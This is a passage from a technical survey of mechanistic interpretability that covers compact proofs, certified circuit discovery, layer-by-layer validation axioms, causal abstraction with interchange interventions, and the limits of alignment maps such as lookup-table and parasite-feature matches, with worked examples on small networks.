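The averaging step recovers a relation between values that is lost when terms are minimised separately. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid lower bound, but it lets y take a different value in each. If f is −y, g is y, and y lies between 0 and 1, the separate minima add up to −1, although the true sum is always 0. Gross and colleagues move the average of g over z into the first term before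 minimising. In this example, the first term becomes −y + y = 0, the second also becomes 0, and the bound is exact.

Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplifications fitted the network better tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately. The worst-case error in the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

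Later work extended the method to other components. The 2024 networks had no ReLU layers, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how such a layer helps a network add numbers modulo a fixed number. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a trained model that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The error bound after each layer has the form

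new error ≤ K · (previous error) + (error added at this layer)

where K limits how much the layer can amplify a difference. With K = 2 and an added error of 0.1 per layer, the bound after ten layers is already 102.3. On small language models that write children's stories, the bounds are informative for a single feedforward layer but vacuous for a whole model.

### How far the guarantees reach in language models

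*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuit discovery and compact proofs currently work only on small models. For larger language models, most evidence about circuits still comes from tests whose results often depend on the examples used.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also worked on another, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on such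 questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A circuit with a high score may still combine several mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means it matches the full model. The circuits found on each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task. Rai and colleagues conclude that the mixed circuit combines two mechanisms.

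One available guarantee concerns the choice of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, exclude it if the method leaves it out equally often, and otherwise leave it undecided. If each example is dropped with probability p, the decisions are certified for up to

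r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, rounded down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. The certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence, and Anani and colleagues applied it to models up to GPT-2 Small. It concerns which components the method selects, not whether the circuit agrees with the model on new inputs. In their experiments, though, certified circuits also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar data.

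Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, but only after removing the model's normalisation layers to make proofs easier. The circuit, extracted from the modified model by ordinary pruning, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In two rounds of tests, it was right on all 256 new prompts, but in a third round it missed one of 512. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that was exact on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

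Somani therefore replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs and retrained only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three connections. A solver proved that it gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that the answer stays the same under small changes to the circuit's final internal state. Running the circuit on the list would have shown that the answers are right, but not that they survive every such change. The proof covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The proof also doesn't show that the original model relied on the replaced heads. With two of them switched off, that model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

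## Matching a symbolic program to the network layer by layer

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. To explain that, researchers write down an algorithm and give evidence that the network follows it. There is no agreed standard for that evidence, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition inspired by abstract interpretation. Under this definition, an explanation is a program that works on readable symbols, has as many stages as the network, and agrees with it at every stage on most inputs.

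### From activations to symbols and back

The researcher divides the network into stages, such as layers or blocks, and writes one program stage for each. Between stages, an abstraction function α turns activations into symbols, and a concretisation function γ turns symbols back into activations.

The running example has two stages. The first computes h1 and h2, and the second adds them and gives the class. Suppose the explanation is this program:

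1. Take the distance between the inputs, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Answer "different" if the result is above 0.5, and "same" otherwise.

α adds h1 and h2 and rounds the sum, while γ turns a rounded distance d into the activations h1 = d and h2 = 0. In verification, γ(0.5) would be the set of all activation pairs whose sum rounds to 0.5. Some sums lie above the threshold and some below, so a verifier would find both classes and reach no conclusion. This framework doesn't require α and γ to form a Galois connection, and here γ(0.5) is the single pair (0.5, 0). The program therefore always gives a definite answer, which is wrong for the input (0.54, 0).

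### The four tests

Let f(x) be the network's final answer, which must be discrete, such as a class. Let Nᵢ(x) be the network's activations after stage i, and Rᵢ the rest of the network after that stage. Let pᵢ be stage i of the program, and Sᵢ(x) the program's symbols after that stage. Palumbo and colleagues state four axioms, each of which must hold at every stage with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs x from a stated distribution.

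| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Sᵢ(x) | The program, run from the start, has the same symbols as the network |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))) | One program stage, given the network's own previous state, produces the right symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Sᵢ(x))) | Replacing the first i network stages with the program leaves the answer unchanged |
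| Component replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))))) | Replacing only stage i leaves the answer unchanged |

In the running example, with inputs uniform over the unit square, the symbols after stage 1 always match, so both equivalence errors are zero there. The other tests all fail when the distance is between 0.5 and 0.55, which happens with probability 0.5² − 0.45² = 4.75%. If every input came from that range, the same explanation would fail every time.

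To estimate ε, Palumbo and colleagues count the failures on a test set and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If none of the n test inputs fails, the upper end is the ε that solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n.

### How errors add up across stages

Even if every stage satisfies component equivalence with a small error ε, that doesn't guarantee a small error for the whole program.

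1. If the symbols match after stage i − 1, the next program stage receives the same symbols as it did in the component test.
2. If that component test also succeeds, the symbols match after stage i.
3. A mismatch after stage i therefore requires a mismatch after stage i − 1 or a failure at stage i, so its probability grows by at most ε per stage.

This is a union bound, and after i stages it gives an error of at most iε. With 20 components and an error of 5% in each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The program can be wrong on every input if each component fails on a different 5% of the inputs and no later stage corrects the mistake. Even if the failures were independent, the chance of getting through all 20 stages without one would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

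Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound for replaceability only by assuming that every network stage is invertible and that γ exactly undoes α. A ReLU layer usually isn't invertible, so they test the prefixes directly.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of two literals (variables or their negations). A clause is true if at least one of its literals is, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. It reached 99.76% accuracy. Their explanation has three stages:

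1. The first block parses the text into clauses, storing each clause at the position of its second literal.
2. The second block, up to its hidden layer, tries assignments. Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons matter, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy.
3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active enough.

After the first stage, α maps the activations to the possible clause whose average representation is closest, and γ maps that clause back to its average representation. After the second stage, α records which of the 34 neurons exceed 0.5, and γ sets those neurons to 2 and the other hidden neurons to 0.

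Stage 2 has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The other version uses small decision trees, which can also require that some assignment does not satisfy it. The table gives upper limits on the error, calculated from a test set of 80,000 formulas.

| Axiom | Parsing | Trying assignments: trees | Trying assignments: simple | Final answer: trees | Final answer: simple |
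|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

Each figure is a separate 95% limit, so the confidence that all of them hold at once is lower.

The parsing stage matched on every test formula if "a or b" counts as the same clause as "b or a". If order matters, the limit on the error rises to 84.9%. Palumbo and colleagues argue that order doesn't matter here because the second block treats both forms almost alike. The errors of 18.2% and 30.9% are less severe than they look, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a mismatch.

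The trees predict the neurons better, but the simple version predicts the final answer better because its published lists together cover all 32 possible assignments. This makes it a correct 2-SAT solver, so it disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The limit of 0.29% is therefore an estimate of the network's own error rate, which was 0.24% on its original test data. Any correct solver would get the same score for the final answer, however it worked, so the evidence that the network tries assignments has to come from the tests on its hidden neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for comparing interpretability scores with a null baseline, and this comparison shows why one is useful.

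The tree version makes mistakes of its own. An assignment can be written as five letters, so that TTFFF makes the first two variables true and the rest false. One neuron's rule requires that TTFFF satisfy the formula and FTFTF not satisfy it, and another neuron's rule requires the reverse. If these are the only two satisfying assignments, the formula meets neither rule, nor any of the other 32, so the program answers "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. Eight clauses are enough to write such a formula, and adding two redundant clauses brings it to ten.

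The results also depend on the value γ assigns to active neurons. Lowering it to 0.5 raised the replaceability limit at stage 2 from 1.28% to 24.9% for the trees, and from 0.29% to 13.5% for the simple version. Real neurons often stay below 2, and the network may then add up moderate activations from several of them. The good replaceability scores therefore depend partly on activations stronger than the network typically produces.

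### What the prefix tests add

For the tree version, adding up the errors from the component tests guarantees only that the error in the final answer is at most about 18.6%. The prefix test gave a much lower limit of 1.28%, because a single active neuron is enough for "satisfiable" and most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the answer.

Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately damaged the explanation by replacing each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affects between 9% and 10% of formulas. The component errors at the second and third stages didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own state. The prefix equivalence error for the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

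They present this as evidence that leaving out the prefix tests is dangerous, but the component test on the parsing stage also detected the damage, with its error rising from 0.004% to 9.4%. Without the prefix tests, a researcher would have known that the parser was faulty, but not how much this affected the answer. The component errors add up to a limit of 28%, about nine times the measured error.

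### A network that adds modulo 113

The second case study uses an explanation that Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. A transformer with one block receives two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. According to the explanation:

1. The embedding represents a and b by their sines and cosines at five frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. The attention layer and the first half of the feedforward layer combine these, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
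3. The remaining layers compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c, add the results for the five frequencies, and pick the c with the largest sum. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the sum reaches its maximum of 5.

Nanda and colleagues had given evidence similar to that from the two component tests, but none for the prefixes. Palumbo and colleagues found no failures of any of the four axioms on the test set, which puts an upper limit of 0.0335% on the failure rate.

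At the second stage, this result is weaker than it looks. The symbols there are real numbers, which would almost never match exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream, in the program and in the network. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the equivalence error was 100%. With the looser rule based on downstream effects, the equivalence tests at this stage mostly repeat what the output tests already measure. There is good evidence that the second stage carries what the later layers need, but weaker evidence that it holds those particular sines and cosines accurately. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rule limits how well the equivalence tests can validate internal behaviour.

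### A sample of inputs and all inputs

A verifier's proof covers every input in a region, while these axioms allow failures on a fraction ε of inputs, which can lie anywhere. If one formula in 100,000 breaks the parsing stage, a random test set of 80,000 has a 45% chance of containing no such formula. There are up to 10²⁰ formulas of this length, so even a tiny fraction can mean a huge number of failures, and an attacker may search for them.

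The limits also apply only to the distribution the test set was drawn from. Half of the 2-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable, so if all the failures happened on that half, an overall failure rate of 1.28% would mean a rate of 2.56% on unsatisfiable formulas. More generally, if a new distribution makes no input more than K times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of K.

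*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers designed so that their learned computation can be extracted as Python code. One extracted program correctly counts seven occurrences of an item but can't output the answer, because seven isn't among its labels. A test set without such an input would miss this failure, so the paper uses a formal verifier to search for violations and confirms them by running the program.

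When there are few possible inputs, a researcher can test all of them. The modular-addition network has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, and the test set contained about 8,900 of them, so a full check would have been easy. Somani ran a full check on two small tasks with 128 inputs each.

Requiring agreement on every input also has a drawback. The network makes some mistakes, so the simple 2-SAT program would fail such a test, as would every other correct solver. An explanation that disagreed with the network on one input would fail the same way as one that disagreed on a third of them, so the test wouldn't measure how well an explanation describes typical behaviour.

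Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds over whole regions for a different kind of explanation. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a language model's activations from a small number of active features, which researchers label in words. Replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym changed many features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the lists of the 20 strongest features before and after the replacement overlapped by 27%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

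They then used a verifier to bound the largest reconstruction error over a region of activations around each sentence. Both the bounds and the errors found by adversarial attacks grew in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay on the list. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

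Each of these bounds covers one layer. To combine them into a guarantee for the whole model, the outputs of each block must lie inside the region verified for the next block. Checking this serves the same purpose as a prefix test, but covers every input in the region. Ladner and Althoff haven't met this condition yet, and at layer 6 the verified region was about five times too small. They also built the regions from sampled activations, so some paraphrases may fall outside them.

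Later layers can magnify numerical errors, so these errors add up differently from probabilities of failure. The error bound for crosscoders includes this magnification, and *BlockCert* proves a bound of the same form for transformer blocks, with a separate magnification factor for each block. The theorem needs error limits that hold for every input, but its certificates cover only a given dataset. The replacement blocks also copy the original weights, so they don't explain anything.

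### Explanations that pass without describing the network

Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but concede that they may not be sufficient in all cases. One reason is that α and γ can perform computation that the program should perform. In the running example, a program could decide the class in its first stage and pass it on in the second. α could return "different" if h1 + h2 is above 0.5 and "same" otherwise, and γ could return (1, 0) for "different" and (0, 0) for "same". All four axioms would then hold on every input. But the network adds h1 and h2 and compares the sum with the threshold only in its second stage, so the explanation would put the decision in the wrong stage.

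Restricting α and γ to simple functions reduces this problem. Palumbo and colleagues discuss two explanations that differ only in whether an internal value is x or 1/x. The axioms distinguish the two explanations if α and γ must be linear, but not if they are unrestricted, because α can then convert one into the other.

Redundancy can also hide mistakes in an explanation. If two parts of a network hold copies of the same information and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing either part alone may leave the answer unchanged, because later stages can use the other copy. Replacing both together would reveal the error, but with n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to test. Palumbo and colleagues give a preliminary axiom for this case and note that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

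No later paper seems to have applied or disputed these axioms by name. Palumbo and colleagues outline how to apply them to a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. They don't apply them because the published explanation of the circuit leaves out key details, such as how the model combines the outputs of attention heads that do the same job.

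Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also require a map from the explanation back to each component, with an error tolerance. They state that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, which is true when the match is exact. With a tolerance, errors can build up across components.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that stay valid however often a researcher checks the results. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance, and it can be too optimistic if they keep checking and stop when the results look good. The method can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still refers to the original distribution. If half of the interventions come from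 this targeted search, no result needs a weight above 2. The inputs still come from ordinary random sampling, so the method can miss rare ones.

Palumbo and colleagues also propose two stricter axioms that they don't test. Both require that the program can be compiled into a neural network with the same architecture as the original, and the stronger one also requires the same weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from a trained transformer and rewrite it as a program in RASP, a family of languages designed to match transformer operations. They then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient. On small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, this often produced simple, readable programs when the network also handled inputs longer than those in its training data.

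## Causal abstraction and the comparison of interventions

The layer-by-layer axioms compare a program with a network on one input at a time. Causal abstraction also requires the two to agree when someone forces an internal variable to a value it would not have had on that input. This can rule out explanations that fit every ordinary run.

### Two programs that only an intervention can separate

Suppose the inputs in the running example can only be 0 or 1. Then h1 is 1 for the input (1, 0), h2 is 1 for (0, 1), and each is 0 otherwise. Two programs could explain this network, and both begin by computing U ("x1 is 1 and x2 is 0") and V ("x2 is 1 and x1 is 0").

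- Program P answers "different" if at least one of U and V is true.
- Program Q answers "different" if exactly one of them is true.

No input makes both U and V true, so both programs agree with the network at every stage on all four inputs, and both satisfy the four axioms without error. An interchange intervention can separate them:

1. Run the network on a source input, (1, 0), and record h1, which is 1.
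2. Run it on a base input, (0, 1), but force h1 to the recorded value. Since h2 is also 1, y is 2 and the class is "different".
3. Do the same in each program, taking U from the source and V from the base. Both are now true, so P answers "different" and Q answers "same".

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the fraction of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the hypothesized algorithm's, and takes a high value to mean that the network faithfully implements that algorithm. Here the network behaves like program P, and there are 32 possible interventions (four bases, four sources and two variables). P matches the network on all 32. Program Q is wrong but matches on 30, so it still scores 94%.

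A program that matches a network only on inputs and outputs shows what the network does for each input. If the two also match under interventions, the program shows what the network would have done if an internal variable had been different. These counterfactuals carry over between the program and the network, but only for the variables in the program and the interventions that the match covers.

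### From single neurons to directions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. The comparison then needs two maps:

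- τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.
- ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

A verifier's abstraction only has to contain the true result, but this definition requires equality.

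An exact transformation doesn't have to show where the network stores each variable. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns each variable its own group of neurons and computes the variable from that group alone. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal (B1), whether the last two are equal (B2), and whether B1 and B2 agree. The first layer of their network consists of two copies of the running example's hidden layer. If a is |x1 − x2| and b is |x3 − x4|, the network's output is

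y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99·(a + b))

and the answer is "yes" if y is zero. (The minus sign before 0.99 is necessary, since with a plus sign the network would answer "no" when both pairs differ.) B1 corresponds to the first two hidden neurons and is true if they are equal.

This correspondence holds only for values that some input can produce. Setting both neurons of the first pair to 1 makes them equal, so B1 should be true, but a is then 2 and the network treats the pair as different. Interchange interventions on a whole group avoid this problem because they copy both values from a real run.

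Trained networks rarely keep variables in separate neurons. Suppose two neurons hold n1 = u + v and n2 = u − v. In the base, u = 1 and v = 0, so both neurons are 1. In the source, u = 0 and v = 1, so n1 = 1 and n2 = −1. We want to replace only u in the base with its source value. Copying n1 from the source changes nothing, and copying n2 changes both u and v. Instead, we can compute u and v from the neurons, replace u, and convert back.

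The alignment map φ makes this conversion and must be invertible. A distributed abstraction is a constructive abstraction of the network after φ has re-expressed its activations. To intervene, researchers apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and apply the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's. In the original form of DAS, φ is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the four-input task with more complex inputs, researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons but could match it after rotating the activations.

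In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates preserve a constructive abstraction. Suppose two binary coordinates X1 and X2 each represent one concept, and we switch to Y1 = X1 ⊕ X2 and Y2 = X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means setting Y1 to the value of Y2 instead of to a fixed value, and the first concept depends on both coordinates. The abstraction is still exact but no longer constructive. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction on a given set of blocks exactly when it is an invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Other changes preserve some of these abstractions but not all.

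### Matching any algorithm to any network

Nothing in the definition of a distributed abstraction limits how complicated φ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the definition trivial. Their theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, and it has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they can be put in a list. This is true of texts and digital images.
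2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activations make that answer the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a distributed abstraction of the network. A layer with two coordinates and three possible inputs is enough to illustrate the proof. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is spare.

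1. Let φ send the activations for the three inputs to (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). Either number is enough to identify the input, so the first coordinate determines the algorithm's variable.
2. With input 1 as the base and input 3 as the source, an interchange intervention produces (0.3, 0.1). No input has these coordinates, and they identify both the base and the source. That is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer.
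3. By assumption 3, some activations make the network give this answer. There are uncountably many of them, so we can choose activations that no input produces and let the inverse of φ send (0.3, 0.1) there.
4. Do the same for every other combination, extend φ to the remaining activations, and continue with the next layer.

The map works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

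The running example shows why assumption 2 matters. A third program, R, computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs "different" if the first is true and the second is false. R is correct on all four inputs, but no alignment map can match it to the hidden layer, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce h1 = h2 = 0. In R, taking the first variable from (0, 0) sometimes gives a different answer than taking it from (1, 1), but in the network both interventions always give the same answer. Shared hidden states like this will rarely rule out a program for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact real arithmetic, transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden states.

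They also tested whether training can find such maps, using reversible neural networks as the alignment map φ. The language task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose the recipient. The models were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even with random weights, models of every size could be aligned with the algorithm, with accuracies of up to 100%. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the alignment map must have supplied the missing computation. Their failure at the task also means that assumption 5 doesn't hold, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

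The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, including before the first step. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. In a separate experiment on small networks that compare pairs of vectors, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy before the networks were trained.

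A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map tested. Further tests suggested that the network contained the necessary information, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps.

### Many explanations for one network

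The theorem relies on complicated maps, but a network can also have many explanations when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and searched for explanations in two ways. One network computed XOR with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

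A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 ways to align their internal variables with neurons at 100% interchange accuracy. These included alignments for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit labellings | Median number of perfect alignments |
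|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment.

The totals overstate the number of distinct competing explanations. A perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal, so some may be other circuits with unnecessary parts added. The task also has only four input combinations, plus some added noise, so there are few chances to detect an incorrect labelling. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. But unnecessary parts can't explain the perfect alignments for two different algorithms. The problem also extends beyond XOR. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

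Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour could use any explanation that does so reliably. Someone who wants to edit the network needs to know more, because two explanations that place the same variable in different neurons can imply different results when one of those neurons is deleted. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally any part it leaves out.

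### Whether linear maps are restrictive enough

The most common reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. These generally can't act as lookup tables, so a hypothesis can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a learned rotation could swap the carry between two addition problems. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

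A linear map would miss any variables that a network may store nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store variables this way, though they know of no example in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a map can create what they call a parasite feature by connecting a direction that merely distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

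For example, suppose a simplified network for adding two-digit numbers has computed t, the tens part of the answer, by some layer, and later layers use t. This layer also contains a number c, which is 1 if the ones digits produced a carry and −1 if they didn't, but later layers don't use c. The hypothesis is that the carry is still a separate variable at this layer and has not yet been added to the tens. Let φ be the invertible linear map that sends (c, t) to (c, t − c/2).

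1. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, so c = 1 and t = 9. The map gives (1, 8.5).
2. The source is 18 + 11 = 29, so c = −1. Copying this value gives (−1, 8.5).
3. Inverting the map gives t = 8.5 − 0.5 = 8, so the network answers 81.

The hypothesis also predicts 81, because removing the carry lowers the tens part by 1. Its prediction matches the network's output for every base and source, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet the hypothesis is false. The network has already added the carry and no longer uses c, so the connection between c and the answer comes from the map.

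The 2026 paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs, another must control the output, and the spread within each group must be small compared with the distance to the point where the output changes. A similar theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

The paper's experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was enough to control the carry in two-digit addition, although a rotation alone was not. Removing those two dimensions from the layer lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add, although language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

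They also tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a map with strong effects in the predicted direction. This case is easier to reject because the unmodified model doesn't follow the rule. The addition case is more worrying because the model gives the right answers and the carry algorithm could plausibly explain how it gets them.

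Plotting the two mapped coordinates can help expose a parasite feature. In both false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. The two directions could be lined up for a genuine feature, the subject's grammatical number, which controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues respond to the triviality theorem by accepting its conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map, however complicated, makes the two match. In their view, such a match provides everything a basic causal account requires, because one can use it to answer "what if" questions about the algorithm and to determine how to control the network.

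They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They respond by separating implementation from explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training, and an arbitrary map may not help with either.

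The 2025 experiments support this distinction. The complex alignment maps failed on test sentences with names absent from training, a problem that had not shown up on held-out sentences with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

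The maps promised by the theorem were strikingly difficult to learn for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but training found nearly perfect maps for other algorithms, including in random networks. The suggestion that such maps are strikingly difficult to learn in general therefore goes too far.

Generalisation also doesn't rule out every false match. The map in the simplified addition network works for every new sum because c and t have the same meaning in all of them. But the match doesn't meet one of Geiger and colleagues' conditions for saying that part of a system represents something, which is that the system must use the information. Interchange accuracy can't establish this by itself, since the map may create that use. A more direct test is to remove the aligned directions and measure the model's ordinary performance.

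Another check is whether an intervention produces activations unlike those in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a measure of this difference accounted for about 73% of the variation in interchange accuracy on unfamiliar data. But a parasite feature can pass this check too. In the addition example, t = 8 is a normal value, and the intervened state could be identical to the state another sum produces.

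Testing generalisation to new kinds of input is the most effective of these replies for ruling out lookup tables, and removing the aligned directions is the most effective for ruling out parasite features. Restricting the map helps rule out lookup tables but does not reliably rule out parasite features. The philosophical defence clarifies the purpose of a match, but the claim "this network implements this algorithm" still has almost no content when the map is unrestricted. A match that passes all of these tests is much more informative about the network, though another algorithm or location might also pass them.

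### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this test, they create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. They check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other.

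Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 when each network's own variant is always closer (s/n = 2), and 1 when it is closer only half the time (s/n = 1). A score of 1 means the activations provide no evidence that the algorithms differ.

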